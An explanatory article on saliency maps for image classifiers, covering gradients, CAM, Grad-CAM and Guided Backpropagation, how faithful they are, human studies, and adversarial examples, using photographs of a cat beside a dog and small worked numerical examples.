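# Saliency maps as explanations of image classifiers: a cat beside a dog, several objects, and cluttered scenes

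## How a saliency map is computed from an image classifier

A saliency map is a heat map over an image that scores how much each location mattered to one chosen output of a model. Here the model is an image classifier, a program that takes in a photograph and scores every class on a fixed list, such as "tiger cat", "boxer" or "airliner". People who build or audit classifiers want these maps because the programs are almost unreadable. Each score comes from a long chain of arithmetic that starts from individual pixels, which mean little on their own.

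The need became pressing in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won the ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes, by a wide margin. Soon afterwards, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered part of a photograph with a small gray square, ran the classifier again and noted how far the score fell. They repeated this with the square in different positions across the whole picture. Bau's *Salience Maps* (2024) recounts that the score for "Pomeranian" depended very strongly on the dog's face. This method, called occlusion, is easy to interpret because it changes the picture and measures the result, but it takes hundreds of runs per image, and the size and shape of the square are arbitrary. Most later methods are designed to produce a similar map from a single backward pass through the network.

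### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue, and processes it in layers. In each convolutional layer, a small block of learned weights called a filter slides across the input. At every position, the layer multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products, so the result is large where the input resembles the filter's pattern. A step called ReLU then replaces every negative result with zero.

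The grid of responses from one filter is called a feature map. A layer has many filters, often several hundred, and their feature maps form the input to the next layer. Early filters tend to respond to edges and patches of color, while later ones can respond to an ear or a wheel. Pooling layers along the way shrink the grids. In VGG-16, a network used throughout the saliency literature, the last convolutional feature maps have only 14 × 14 cells, and each cell depends on a large area of the photograph.

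At the end, the network combines the last feature maps into one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes. If a classifier has only two classes, with a logit of 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", softmax gives probabilities of about 88% and 12%. Adding 10 to both logits doesn't change these probabilities. Fur that raises both logits equally therefore has no effect on the probabilities.

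A pixel can raise the probability of "cat" merely by lowering the logit of "dog", so it matters whether a map is computed from the probability or the logit. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the logit, or raw class score, to generate images typical of a class, so that the other classes would not interfere, and used the same score for its saliency maps. The methods below also use the raw score.

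Each training image has only a class label, which doesn't show where the object is. Any information about location in a saliency map therefore comes from what the network learned in order to predict the label.

### The plain gradient

The gradient of an output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when the input changes slightly. If raising a pixel's red value by 0.01 raises the cat logit by 0.03, the gradient at that value is about 3. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, gives the gradients for all the pixels of an image in one backward pass.

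Simonyan and colleagues started from the simplest possible classifier, one whose logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant: $S_c = w^T x + b$. In such a model the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradients. To get a single value per pixel, they took the largest absolute gradient across the color channels:

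$$M_{ij} = \max_{ch} \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ij,ch}} \right|$$

A pixel is bright on this map if a small change to it would change the logit a lot. Taking the absolute value removes the sign, so the map doesn't show whether brightening that pixel in the image would raise or lower the logit.

Simonyan and colleagues expected the bright pixels in a trained network's map to lie on the object, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. They noted that a map might highlight only the most discriminative part of an object, so they used color-based segmentation to extend the highlighted area to the rest. With this step, their entry in the 2013 ImageNet localization contest had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. Their method was not trained on labeled boxes, so the gradients clearly contained some information about location.

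*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) gives a less encouraging example, a photograph of a camera given to GoogLeNet, another standard network. Most of the high-gradient pixels lay outside the camera. To test whether the network was using the background, the researchers blacked out the areas to the left of the camera and above it, then computed the gradients again. Most of the high-gradient pixels still lay outside the camera, and they concluded that gradients do not reflect how important a feature is.

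### Sensitivity is different from contribution

Part of the trouble is that a gradient measures sensitivity to a small change, while a person looking at a saliency map usually wants to know how much each region contributed to the score. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, separate the two with an example from finance. A model predicts capital in ten years from two investments:

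$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar returns far more in the second investment. Suppose someone puts \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second. The total is \$115,000, with \$105,000 from the first and \$10,000 from the second. (The paper prints that last figure as \$1,000, but it must be \$10,000 to give that total.) The investment with the larger gradient therefore made the smaller contribution. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) also points out that sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, while contribution is measured in units of output.

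The calculation that gave \$105,000 and \$10,000 is itself a saliency method, gradient times input:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the gradient multiplied by the input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The estimate is exact for a linear model, but it can be wrong for a deep network in at least two ways.

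When the gradient is multiplied by the input, an input near zero gets almost no credit, whatever its gradient, so the map depends on what zero represents. If the software codes black as zero, a black cat may come out faint on the map because of its color. If the software first subtracts the average training image, as Simonyan and colleagues did, pixels close to the average lose credit instead. Multiplying by the image also copies some of the image's structure into the map, and *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) mentions a known tendency of the method to act as an edge detector.

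The other problem is that a score can level off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) discusses a function of one input that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) writes it as $F = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output is 1 at $x = 2$ and 0 at $x = 0$, so $x$ accounts for the whole difference. But the function is flat at 2, so its gradient there is 0, and gradient times input is $2 \times 0 = 0$. The same could happen with a photograph. If a cat's ears had already raised some internal response to its maximum, slightly altering an ear would not change that response, though removing both ears might change it a lot.

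Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients to fix this. Their method averages the gradient along a path from a blank baseline to the input, then multiplies by the distance between them. In the example, the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half, so the result is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which is correct. A drawback is that someone has to choose the baseline.

### Class activation mapping

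Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, avoided the pixels altogether and built their map from the last feature maps. Their method, class activation mapping or CAM, applies to networks with a particular ending. The network averages each of its last feature maps over all positions, a step known as global average pooling, and computes each logit as a weighted sum of those averages. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $Z$ for the number of positions, $w^c_k$ for the weight that connects feature map $k$ to class $c$, and $b_c$ for the constant, or bias, of that class. Then

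$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \right) + b_c$$

CAM uses the same weights but leaves out the averaging, so that the positions survive:

$$\mathrm{CAM}^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

To see how the two formulas relate, suppose a very small network has two feature maps on a 2 × 2 grid. The first responds to pointed ears and the second to a dog's snout. The cat logit has weight 2 on the first map, weight −1 on the second and a bias of 1.

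| Position | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | CAM for "cat" | Grad-CAM before ReLU | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 8 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Top right | 4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | −2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 6 | −6 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 |

The two feature maps have averages of 3 and 2, so the cat logit is $2 \times 3 - 1 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Each CAM value is twice the first feature map's value minus the second's at the same position. For example, the top-left CAM value is $2 \times 8 - 0 = 16$. The average of the four CAM values is $(16 + 8 - 2 - 6)/4 = 4$, and adding the bias of 1 gives the logit, 5.

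This works for any weights and any grid, because the order of two sums makes no difference:

$$\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \mathrm{CAM}^c_{ij} + b_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij} + b_c = \sum_k w^c_k \left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\right) + b_c = S_c$$

Zhou and colleagues write the pooling step as a sum and set the bias to zero, so in their notation the CAM values add up to the logit. CAM shows exactly how the logit divides among the cells of the last feature maps, which the plain gradient does not.

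However, the map is exact only for those cells. To display it, the software stretches the small grid over the full photograph, which assigns each cell's value to the pixels directly beneath it, even though the cell drew on a much wider area. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, accept this step on the grounds that typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. The approximation is reasonable for a large animal in the middle of the frame but weaker for two small objects side by side.

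Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild existing networks with the required final layers, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points. They used the resulting maps to place boxes around objects with an error of 37.1% on ImageNet's 2014 test, close to the 34.2% of an AlexNet trained on actual boxes. Their example maps often highlight only part of the object, such as the head of a briard (a breed of dog) or a hen.

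### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended the idea to networks with other endings, which have no single weight connecting a feature map to a class. In place of the missing weight they put the average gradient of the logit over all the cells of the feature map:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \mathrm{GradCAM}^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

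In the small network above, adding 1 to one cell of feature map 1 raises that map's average by 1/4 and the cat logit by $2/4 = 0.5$. The gradient is the same in all four cells, so its average, the Grad-CAM weight, is also 0.5. For feature map 2 the weight is −0.25. Each Grad-CAM weight is the CAM weight divided by 4, the number of cells, so every value in the fifth column of the table is a quarter of the CAM value beside it. This constant factor disappears when the software rescales the map for display. Draelos and Carin, who give the general derivation, list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet among the networks that end this way. For several of the most common classifiers, then, CAM and Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer produce the same picture once negative values are removed from both.

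The ReLU sets negative values to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that these values probably belong to other classes in the image, and when they left the ReLU out, the localization error on ImageNet rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. In the example, the four values add up to 4, the logit minus the bias, before the ReLU and to 6 after it. The total rises because the ReLU removes the evidence against "cat", in this case the snout, and keeps all the evidence for it.

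Most software rescales each map so that its highest value becomes 1. A class with a logit near zero can then produce a map as vivid as that of the top-scoring class, so the colors alone do not show which class scored higher.

If more layers follow the last feature maps, as in VGG-16, the gradient generally differs between cells, and Grad-CAM loses those differences by averaging. A detector might count in favor of a class at the top of the picture and against it at the bottom, but Grad-CAM can give it only one weight. Bau observes that the averaging has no simple theoretical justification and is used because it has been found to work well in practice. Draelos and Carin omit it in their variant, HiResCAM.

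### Faithfulness and localization

Any of these maps can be judged by two different standards, faithfulness and localization. Faithfulness is how accurately a map shows what the model used, regardless of what a person would have looked at. For images, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) requires the map to mark every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. Localization is how well the map's bright areas match the labeled object. One common measure, the pointing game, checks whether the single brightest point lies on the object. Another measures the share of the map's total brightness that lies on the object.

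Draelos and Carin give the example of a classifier that has learned to identify boats by the water around them. A faithful map would highlight the water and score zero on localization, while a map that highlighted the hull would score perfectly despite misrepresenting how the classifier identifies boats.

Localization is much easier to measure than faithfulness, because people can draw a box around a boat but not around the evidence a network used. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about language models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, since if they understood the model that well they would not need the explanation. People can judge plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no method to be faithful on every input, and they would rather ask how faithful a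 method is, and on which inputs.

When the correct saliency map is unknown, the usual check is to change the image and measure how the classifier's score changes. Selvaraju and colleagues did this by comparing Grad-CAM with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation was 0.254, on a scale where 1 means that the two order the regions identically. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method with a modified backward pass, reached 0.168. These results support their conclusion that Grad-CAM was the more faithful of the two, but a correlation of 0.254 also means that Grad-CAM and occlusion often disagreed about which regions mattered.

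Saliency maps can improve in localization without becoming more faithful. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a ResNet-50 to sort brain scans into three types of tumor. They trained a second version with an added incentive to keep its Grad-CAM maps consistent when the scan was flipped or cropped. The map's brightest point fell inside the tumor in 27% of scans for the first version and 36% for the second. Three tests of faithfulness showed no consistent improvement. The score improved from 0.73 to 0.78 on a test that restores pixels in the map's order of importance, worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 on one that removes them in that order, and stayed at 0.57 on the third. The study used one dataset and one random seed, so each small difference means little by itself, but a general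 gain in faithfulness should have improved more than one of the three scores.

The results for pituitary tumors in that study are harder to interpret. Both versions classified more than 94% of these tumors correctly, yet the brightest point landed in the tumor less than 13% of the time. Earlier work on the same scans had shown that tumor type can be predicted from anatomy outside the tumor. Grad-CAM may have highlighted the wrong place, or the classifier may have relied on the surrounding anatomy and Grad-CAM showed this correctly. Akter and colleagues leave the question open because their measurements cannot distinguish between these explanations.

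The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives VGG-16 an ordinary photograph of a dog behind a book. The network's top class is "greyhound", at 35%, but the Grad-CAM map for that class highlights only the book. The chapter calls this senseless, and it may be, because VGG-16 is one of the networks for which Grad-CAM's averaging loses information. But we cannot rule out from the map alone that something about the book raised the greyhound score.

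When a saliency map leaves an object dark, the map may have failed, or the classifier may not have used that object. Settling which takes two measurements, and *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) makes both on mammograms. The first removes the pixels that the map ranks highest and checks whether the classifier's score falls further than when the lowest-ranked pixels are removed first. The second ignores the map, fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue, and compares the drop in score with the drop from filling in patches of the same shape elsewhere. On the photograph of the dog, the first measurement would mean covering the book and the second would mean covering the dog. A picture with several objects needs the second measurement for each one, because the same question arises for every object that the map leaves dark.

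## A photograph of a cat and a dog

Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM with a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. VGG-16 gives "boxer" a probability of 0.40 and "tiger cat" about 0.1, and both labels are correct. This makes the photograph a convenient test, because researchers can compute a map for each class and see whether the bright area moves from one animal to the other. They call a map class-discriminative if it changes when they compute it for a different class.

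Guided Backpropagation, the gradient method with a modified backward pass, produces almost the same map for "tiger cat" as for "boxer", a sharp drawing of both animals. Selvaraju and colleagues call the two maps indistinguishable. The Grad-CAM maps are blurry, but the "tiger cat" map covers only the cat and the "boxer" map covers only the dog.

A map that highlights the right animal is not necessarily faithful to the classifier. The best evidence that these maps are faithful is that they look very similar to the occlusion maps of the same photograph, though the two methods agreed much less closely in the paper's larger comparison.

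The dog is dark in the cat map, but the map doesn't show whether the dog lowered the cat score or had no effect on it, because Grad-CAM's final ReLU turns both cases into zero. Selvaraju and colleagues offer a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients, so that the map highlights whatever counted against the class, and they call the result a counterfactual explanation. The small network with an ear detector and a snout detector had values of 4, 2, −0.5 and −1.5 before the ReLU. The variant would turn these into 0, 0, 0.5 and 1.5, so its map would highlight the snout.

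### Why Guided Backpropagation ignores the class

All the gradient methods work backward through the network, one layer at a time. At each ReLU the software has two numbers: $x$, the value that entered the ReLU when the network processed the photograph, and $g$, the gradient arriving from the layers above. The methods differ only in when they pass $g$ to the layer below. The table below includes deconvolution, which Zeiler and Fergus proposed alongside occlusion.

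| Method | Lets $g$ through when | $x=3,\ g=2$ | $x=3,\ g=-2$ | $x=-3,\ g=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | $x>0$ | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Deconvolution | $g>0$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Guided Backpropagation | $x>0$ and $g>0$ | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The condition on $x$ follows from ordinary calculus, since a ReLU is flat for negative inputs, but the condition on $g$ does not. That condition discards every negative gradient, and so every path by which a detector lowers the score. A cat score and a dog score differ largely in which detectors raise them and which lower them, so discarding the negative gradients at every layer removes much of what distinguishes the two classes.

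Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what remains. They began with a network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a layer of class scores, all with random weights. A tiny example shows the mechanism. Take a patch of two pixels, the first bright and the second dark, written (1, 0), and four filters that respond to it:

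| Filter | Response to the patch | Weight for "cat" | Weight for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| (1, −2) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| (2, −1) | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The plain gradient adds up the filters, each multiplied by its class weight. For "cat" the sum is (−2, −2) and for "dog" it is (2, −4), so the two maps differ. Guided Backpropagation keeps only the positive weights. For "cat" it adds the first two filters and gets (2, 0), and for "dog" it adds the last two and gets (4, 0). After rescaling, both maps are (1, 0), which is identical to the patch.

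These numbers cancel exactly because they were chosen to, but with many random filters something similar happens on average. For a patch $y$, filters $w_i$ and class weights $v_i$, Guided Backpropagation computes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(v_i,0)\;\mathbb{1}[w_i\cdot y>0]\;w_i \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max(v,0)\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}[w\cdot y>0]\,w\big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The class enters only through the weights $v_i$, and the average of their positive parts is about the same for every class. The other factor averages the filters that respond to the patch. All of them lean toward $y$, while their components in other directions cancel, so the average points along $y$. When the software puts the patches back together, the photograph reappears. With the plain gradient, $v$ takes the place of $\max(v,0)$. Its average is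 zero, and only noise remains.

Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters of 3 × 3 pixels in three colors are enough to recover each patch with an error below 0.1. In their experiment, an untrained network with 256 larger random filters produced a recognizable picture of a tabby cat, so a recognizable cat in a Guided Backpropagation map is no evidence that a network has recognized a cat. The quality of the picture also depends on the filters covering small patches. A network whose hidden units each took in the whole image gave a worse result with 70,000 units than the convolutional network did with 64 filters.

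A trained network needs a further argument, because its weights are no longer random. Its filters respond to some patches, such as those with edges, but not to others, so the map becomes a partial copy of the photograph with much of the background missing. Nie and colleagues argue that in VGG-16 every unit of the first layer after the convolutions would give nearly the same partial copy, so any mixture of those copies with positive weights would look the same, whichever class set the weights. They support this by showing that two units picked at random have very similar histograms of weights. This is the weakest step, because two units can have the same histogram but quite different weights at each position.

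The experiments on the trained network are more convincing. In an early form of the weight-randomization test, Nie and colleagues kept VGG-16's trained convolutional layers but gave the later layers random weights, and the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed. They also computed maps for two random classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the distance between the two maps. The average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for Guided Backpropagation or deconvolution.

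But distance alone doesn't show that a map changes in the right way. The plain gradient also had a large average distance in a VGG-16 with random weights, which can't tell classes apart, so some of that distance is noise. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) includes a visual check on another picture of a cat and a dog, using the classes "bull mastiff" and "tiger cat". The maps from three backpropagation methods didn't depend on the class. The map from a smoothed version of the gradient did, but it still highlighted both animals when the class was "tiger cat".

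Other methods share this problem with Guided Backpropagation. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested eight methods that alter the backward pass and found that only DeepLIFT's maps depended on the weights of the later layers. Those layers turn shared features into separate class scores, so a map that doesn't depend on them can hardly depend on the class. *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* (2019) disputes the strongest version of this claim, arguing that Guided Backpropagation's maps do contain some information about the class, and proposes a way to amplify it. Both can be true, since two maps may differ slightly in their numbers and still look identical to a person.

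### Stripes and pointed ears

Grad-CAM locates the cat in the photograph, but its 14 × 14 grid is too coarse to show why the network favored "tiger cat" over some other kind of cat. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore stretch the Grad-CAM map to the size of the photograph and multiply it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. In the result, called Guided Grad-CAM, the Grad-CAM map removes the dog and the sharper guided backpropagation map supplies detail on the cat, so its stripes, pointed ears and eyes stand out. Selvaraju and colleagues describe these features as important for "tiger cat" and single out the stripes.

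The analysis by Nie and colleagues makes this hard to accept from the map alone. All the fine detail comes from Guided Backpropagation, which draws whatever edges pass through the trained filters. The stripes on the map are reasonable evidence that the network detects them. But because stripes have strong edges, they would probably appear even if they had no effect on the "tiger cat" score, as long as the Grad-CAM map was bright over the cat's body. Blurring the stripes and measuring the change in the score would be a better test.

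Another approach is to look at the detectors themselves. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018), an interactive article in the online journal Distill, does this for GoogLeNet. Its running example is a photograph of a Labrador retriever puppy beside a kitten. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) reproduce the photograph in their announcement of the article. One display shows the evidence for "Labrador retriever" and for "tiger cat" side by side.

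For each detector in a layer, the researchers generated an image that strongly activates it. Some of these images look like floppy ears, dog snouts or fur. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to respond to slightly different lengths, amounts of droop and surroundings. At any position in the photograph, the display shows the images for the most active detectors, whereas a heat map would show a single color.

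A heat map loses this information because it adds up all the detectors at each position. Suppose that at one point on a head, a pointed-ear detector adds 5 to the cat score and a floppy-ear detector subtracts 3, while at a point on the body, a fur detector adds 2. Both points get a value of 2 and the same color. One can instead keep the detectors separate and add up the positions, which Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues call channel attribution. In the small network with two detectors, the ear detector contributes 6 to the cat logit and the snout detector contributes −2. These add up to 4, which is also the average of the four cells of the CAM map, because both methods divide the same total.

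For the photograph of the puppy and kitten, a list like this can show that a floppy-ear detector raised the score for "Labrador retriever", which a bright patch on the puppy's head cannot show. But the list doesn't show where the detector responded, so the display adds a heat map for each detector. Keeping every detector separate at every position would produce tens of thousands of values per image, too many to read.

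Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues call their displays speculative and give reasons for caution. They chose GoogLeNet because its detectors seem unusually meaningful, but some still respond to more than one thing, such as both cats and cars. They also approximate each detector's effect by multiplying its activity by its gradient, which can fail in the same ways as gradient times input. A person chose the name "floppy ear" for a pattern that activates the detector, which may also respond to other things.

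### What people can tell from the maps

Selvaraju and colleagues also tested whether people could tell which class a map was for. They chose photographs with exactly two labeled object categories from the PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset and used each of four methods to make maps for 90 image-category pairs. They showed the maps to 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked which of the two categories each map depicted. Each map received nine answers.

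Workers chose correctly 44.44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation, 53.33% with deconvolution and 61.23% with Guided Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues say the answer options were the two categories in the photograph, so guessing would give 50%. Guided Grad-CAM improved on Guided Backpropagation by almost 17 percentage points, from slightly below chance to 11 points above it.

If the two maps for a photograph look the same, workers should score near 50%, because a worker who names the more prominent object both times will be right once. The shortfall to 44.44% may mean little, since the 810 ratings per method came from only 43 people and 90 pairs and so were not independent. More importantly, people still misread almost four in ten of the Guided Grad-CAM maps, even with only two answers to choose from.

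In a second experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 workers maps from VGG-16 and from AlexNet, the less accurate network, and asked which network seemed more reliable. On a scale from −2 to +2, with positive numbers favoring VGG-16, the average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. The workers were willing to judge a network from Guided Backpropagation maps, which mostly reproduce the photograph, and in this case their judgment was correct. But the experiment included only images that both networks had classified correctly, so it didn't test how people respond to explanations of mistakes.

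*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) is a set of tasks for measuring how useful visual explanations are to people, with 50 participants in each study. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct, without seeing the name of the class. With Grad-CAM maps on ImageNet photographs, they believed 70.8% of the correct predictions and 55.2% of the wrong ones. On photographs of birds, where the classifier had to identify the species, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones.

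Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, a tendency to accept what one is shown. The study had no group that judged predictions without maps, so we can't tell how much of the belief came from the maps and how much from a general readiness to say yes. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) adds that people's ratings on fine scales for vague concepts are unreliable, though its criticism concerns a different kind of explanation. Kim and colleagues also point out that their setting is far from real use by experts. Even so, the maps gave participants little help in spotting errors, especially with the birds.

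Another task is closer to the problem of a cat beside a dog. Participants saw four maps of one image, each for a different class, and had to pick the correct class. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM on ImageNet, participants were right 51.2% of the time when the classifier had been right, and 30.0% when it had been wrong. Because ImageNet photographs often contain several objects, Kim and colleagues repeated the task and showed participants the name of the labeled object. Accuracy on the correctly classified images fell slightly, to 49.2%. Kim and colleagues suggest that the name may have drawn people to the map that best covered the object, which was not always the best clue to the correct class.

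Participants were also asked to pick the class that the classifier had ranked highest. They picked correctly for 48.0% of the images that the classifier got right and 35.6% of those it got wrong. A set of Grad-CAM maps therefore gives some indication of which class ranked highest, but not a reliable one.

### The same photograph, classified as an airliner

Selvaraju and colleagues also tested Grad-CAM on an adversarial version of the photograph of the boxer and the tiger cat, in which they changed the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice but chosen to mislead the network. VGG-16 then gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999, "tiger cat" a probability of $6.5 \times 10^{-17}$ and "boxer" a probability of $1.1 \times 10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still highlighted the cat, and the map for "boxer" the dog.

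Selvaraju and colleagues took this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial changes, or "fairly robust" in the later version of their paper. In their view, the tampering misled the classifier without corrupting the explanation. The same result also supports a less flattering conclusion, that one cannot tell from a Grad-CAM map for a class whether the network chose that class.

The arithmetic of softmax explains how this can happen. As Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, point out, softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, while Grad-CAM usually explains a single logit. The ratio of two probabilities is $e$ raised to the difference between their logits, so in the altered photograph "airliner" led "tiger cat" by

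$$S_{\text{airliner}} - S_{\text{cat}} = \ln\frac{0.9999}{6.5\times10^{-17}} \approx 37.3$$

This gap could have opened because the airliner logit rose, the cat logit fell, or both. Suppose a classifier with three classes has logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "airliner", so that "cat" has a probability of 87%. If an alteration raises the airliner logit to 45 and leaves the others unchanged, the probability of "cat" drops to about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. The cat's Grad-CAM map can stay the same, because its formula doesn't include the airliner logit. The map would change only if the alteration also changed feature maps that matter to the cat logit.

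If the cat logit fell, rescaling could have hidden the change. The classifier's ranking of the two animals also reversed, but each map stayed on the correct animal. In the original photograph, "boxer" was two to four times as probable as "tiger cat", depending on the version of the paper, and in the altered one "tiger cat" was about 5,900 times as probable as "boxer".

Unaltered photographs can produce the same effect. Selvaraju and colleagues show a picture labeled "volcano" that VGG-16 classified as "sandbar" because of its foreground. The map for "volcano" still highlighted the volcano. This helps diagnose the error, because it suggests that the network detected the volcano but gave more weight to something else. But a person who saw only the volcano map could easily conclude that the network had classified the picture correctly.

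The height of a map's peak before rescaling can help show whether a class is present at all, but rescaling for the usual display removes this information. In one localization test, Selvaraju and colleagues computed maps for a network's five top predictions and rejected any class whose map had a maximum below a threshold. They counted a success when a map's brightest point landed on the right object or when they correctly rejected a class. Grad-CAM succeeded 70.58% of the time, compared with 60.30% for a rival method. Contrastive explanations address why one class scored higher than another by comparing the two scores.

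One altered photograph is weak evidence that Grad-CAM maps are robust. Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM*, compared Grad-CAM maps of original and adversarial test images on five networks, including VGG-16, and found a consistent shift in the highlighted region. If each map was for whichever class the network then predicted, a shift is to be expected, because the class being explained changed along with the image. Selvaraju and colleagues kept computing maps for the cat and the dog. The two results are therefore compatible, but the shift makes it unsafe to assume that Grad-CAM maps are generally robust to such alterations.

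Stability can also be a bad sign. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda until VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed greatly, but the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same, as one would expect of a method that redraws the photograph. An exact copy of the photograph would be even more stable, but it would explain nothing. Grad-CAM's maps for the altered photograph of the cat and dog differ from each other, so they are not mere copies of it. One could test whether they are faithful by covering the cat in that photograph and checking whether the cat logit falls. The cat probability is already too close to zero to be useful for this test.

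## Two classifiers that agree on every image but have different maps

fchollet (2020), in *Grad-CAM class activation visualization*, a programming example for the Keras software library, gave another photograph of a cat and a dog to a network called Xception. The two highest logits were 4.61 for "chow", a breed of dog, and 4.38 for "Egyptian cat". The example draws one Grad-CAM map for each.

Softmax uses only the difference between the two logits, so the odds of "chow" over "Egyptian cat" are

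$$\frac{P_{\text{chow}}}{P_{\text{cat}}} = e^{4.6108-4.3836} = e^{0.2272} \approx 1.26$$

or about 1.26 to 1. Adding 10 to every logit would leave these odds and all the probabilities unchanged, since for any number $t$

$$\frac{e^{S_c+t}}{\sum_j e^{S_j+t}} = \frac{e^{t}\,e^{S_c}}{e^{t}\sum_j e^{S_j}} = P_c$$

The number $t$ can even vary from one photograph to the next, as long as it is the same for every class. The predictions would stay the same, but a map computed from a single logit might look completely different.

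### One vector added to every class

Take a network that ends in the way CAM requires, choose a number $u_k$ for each feature map, and add it to that feature map's weight for every class. The new weights are $w^c_k + u_k$, and the new logits are

$$\tilde S_c = S_c + \sum_k u_k \left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\right)$$

The extra term depends on the photograph but not on the class, so softmax cancels it on every possible image. In the CAM map the extra term has a value at each position, and nothing cancels it:

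$$\widetilde{\mathrm{CAM}}{}^c_{ij} = \mathrm{CAM}^c_{ij} + \sum_k u_k A^k_{ij}$$

In the small network with an ear detector and a snout detector, the weights for "cat" were 2 and −1. If the weights for "dog" are 0 and 1, also with a bias of 1, the logits are 5 and 3. Subtracting 2 from both classes' ear weights and adding 2 to both snout weights gives weights of 0 and 1 for "cat" and −2 and 3 for "dog". The logits are then 3 and 1, but the probabilities are still 88% and 12%.

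| Position | "Cat" map, original | "Dog" map, original | "Cat" map, shifted | "Dog" map, shifted | "Cat" minus "dog", either network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (ears) | 16 | 0 | 0 | −16 | 16 |
| Top right (ears) | 8 | 0 | 0 | −8 | 8 |
| Bottom left (snout) | −2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| Bottom right (snout) | −6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | −12 |
| Average | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

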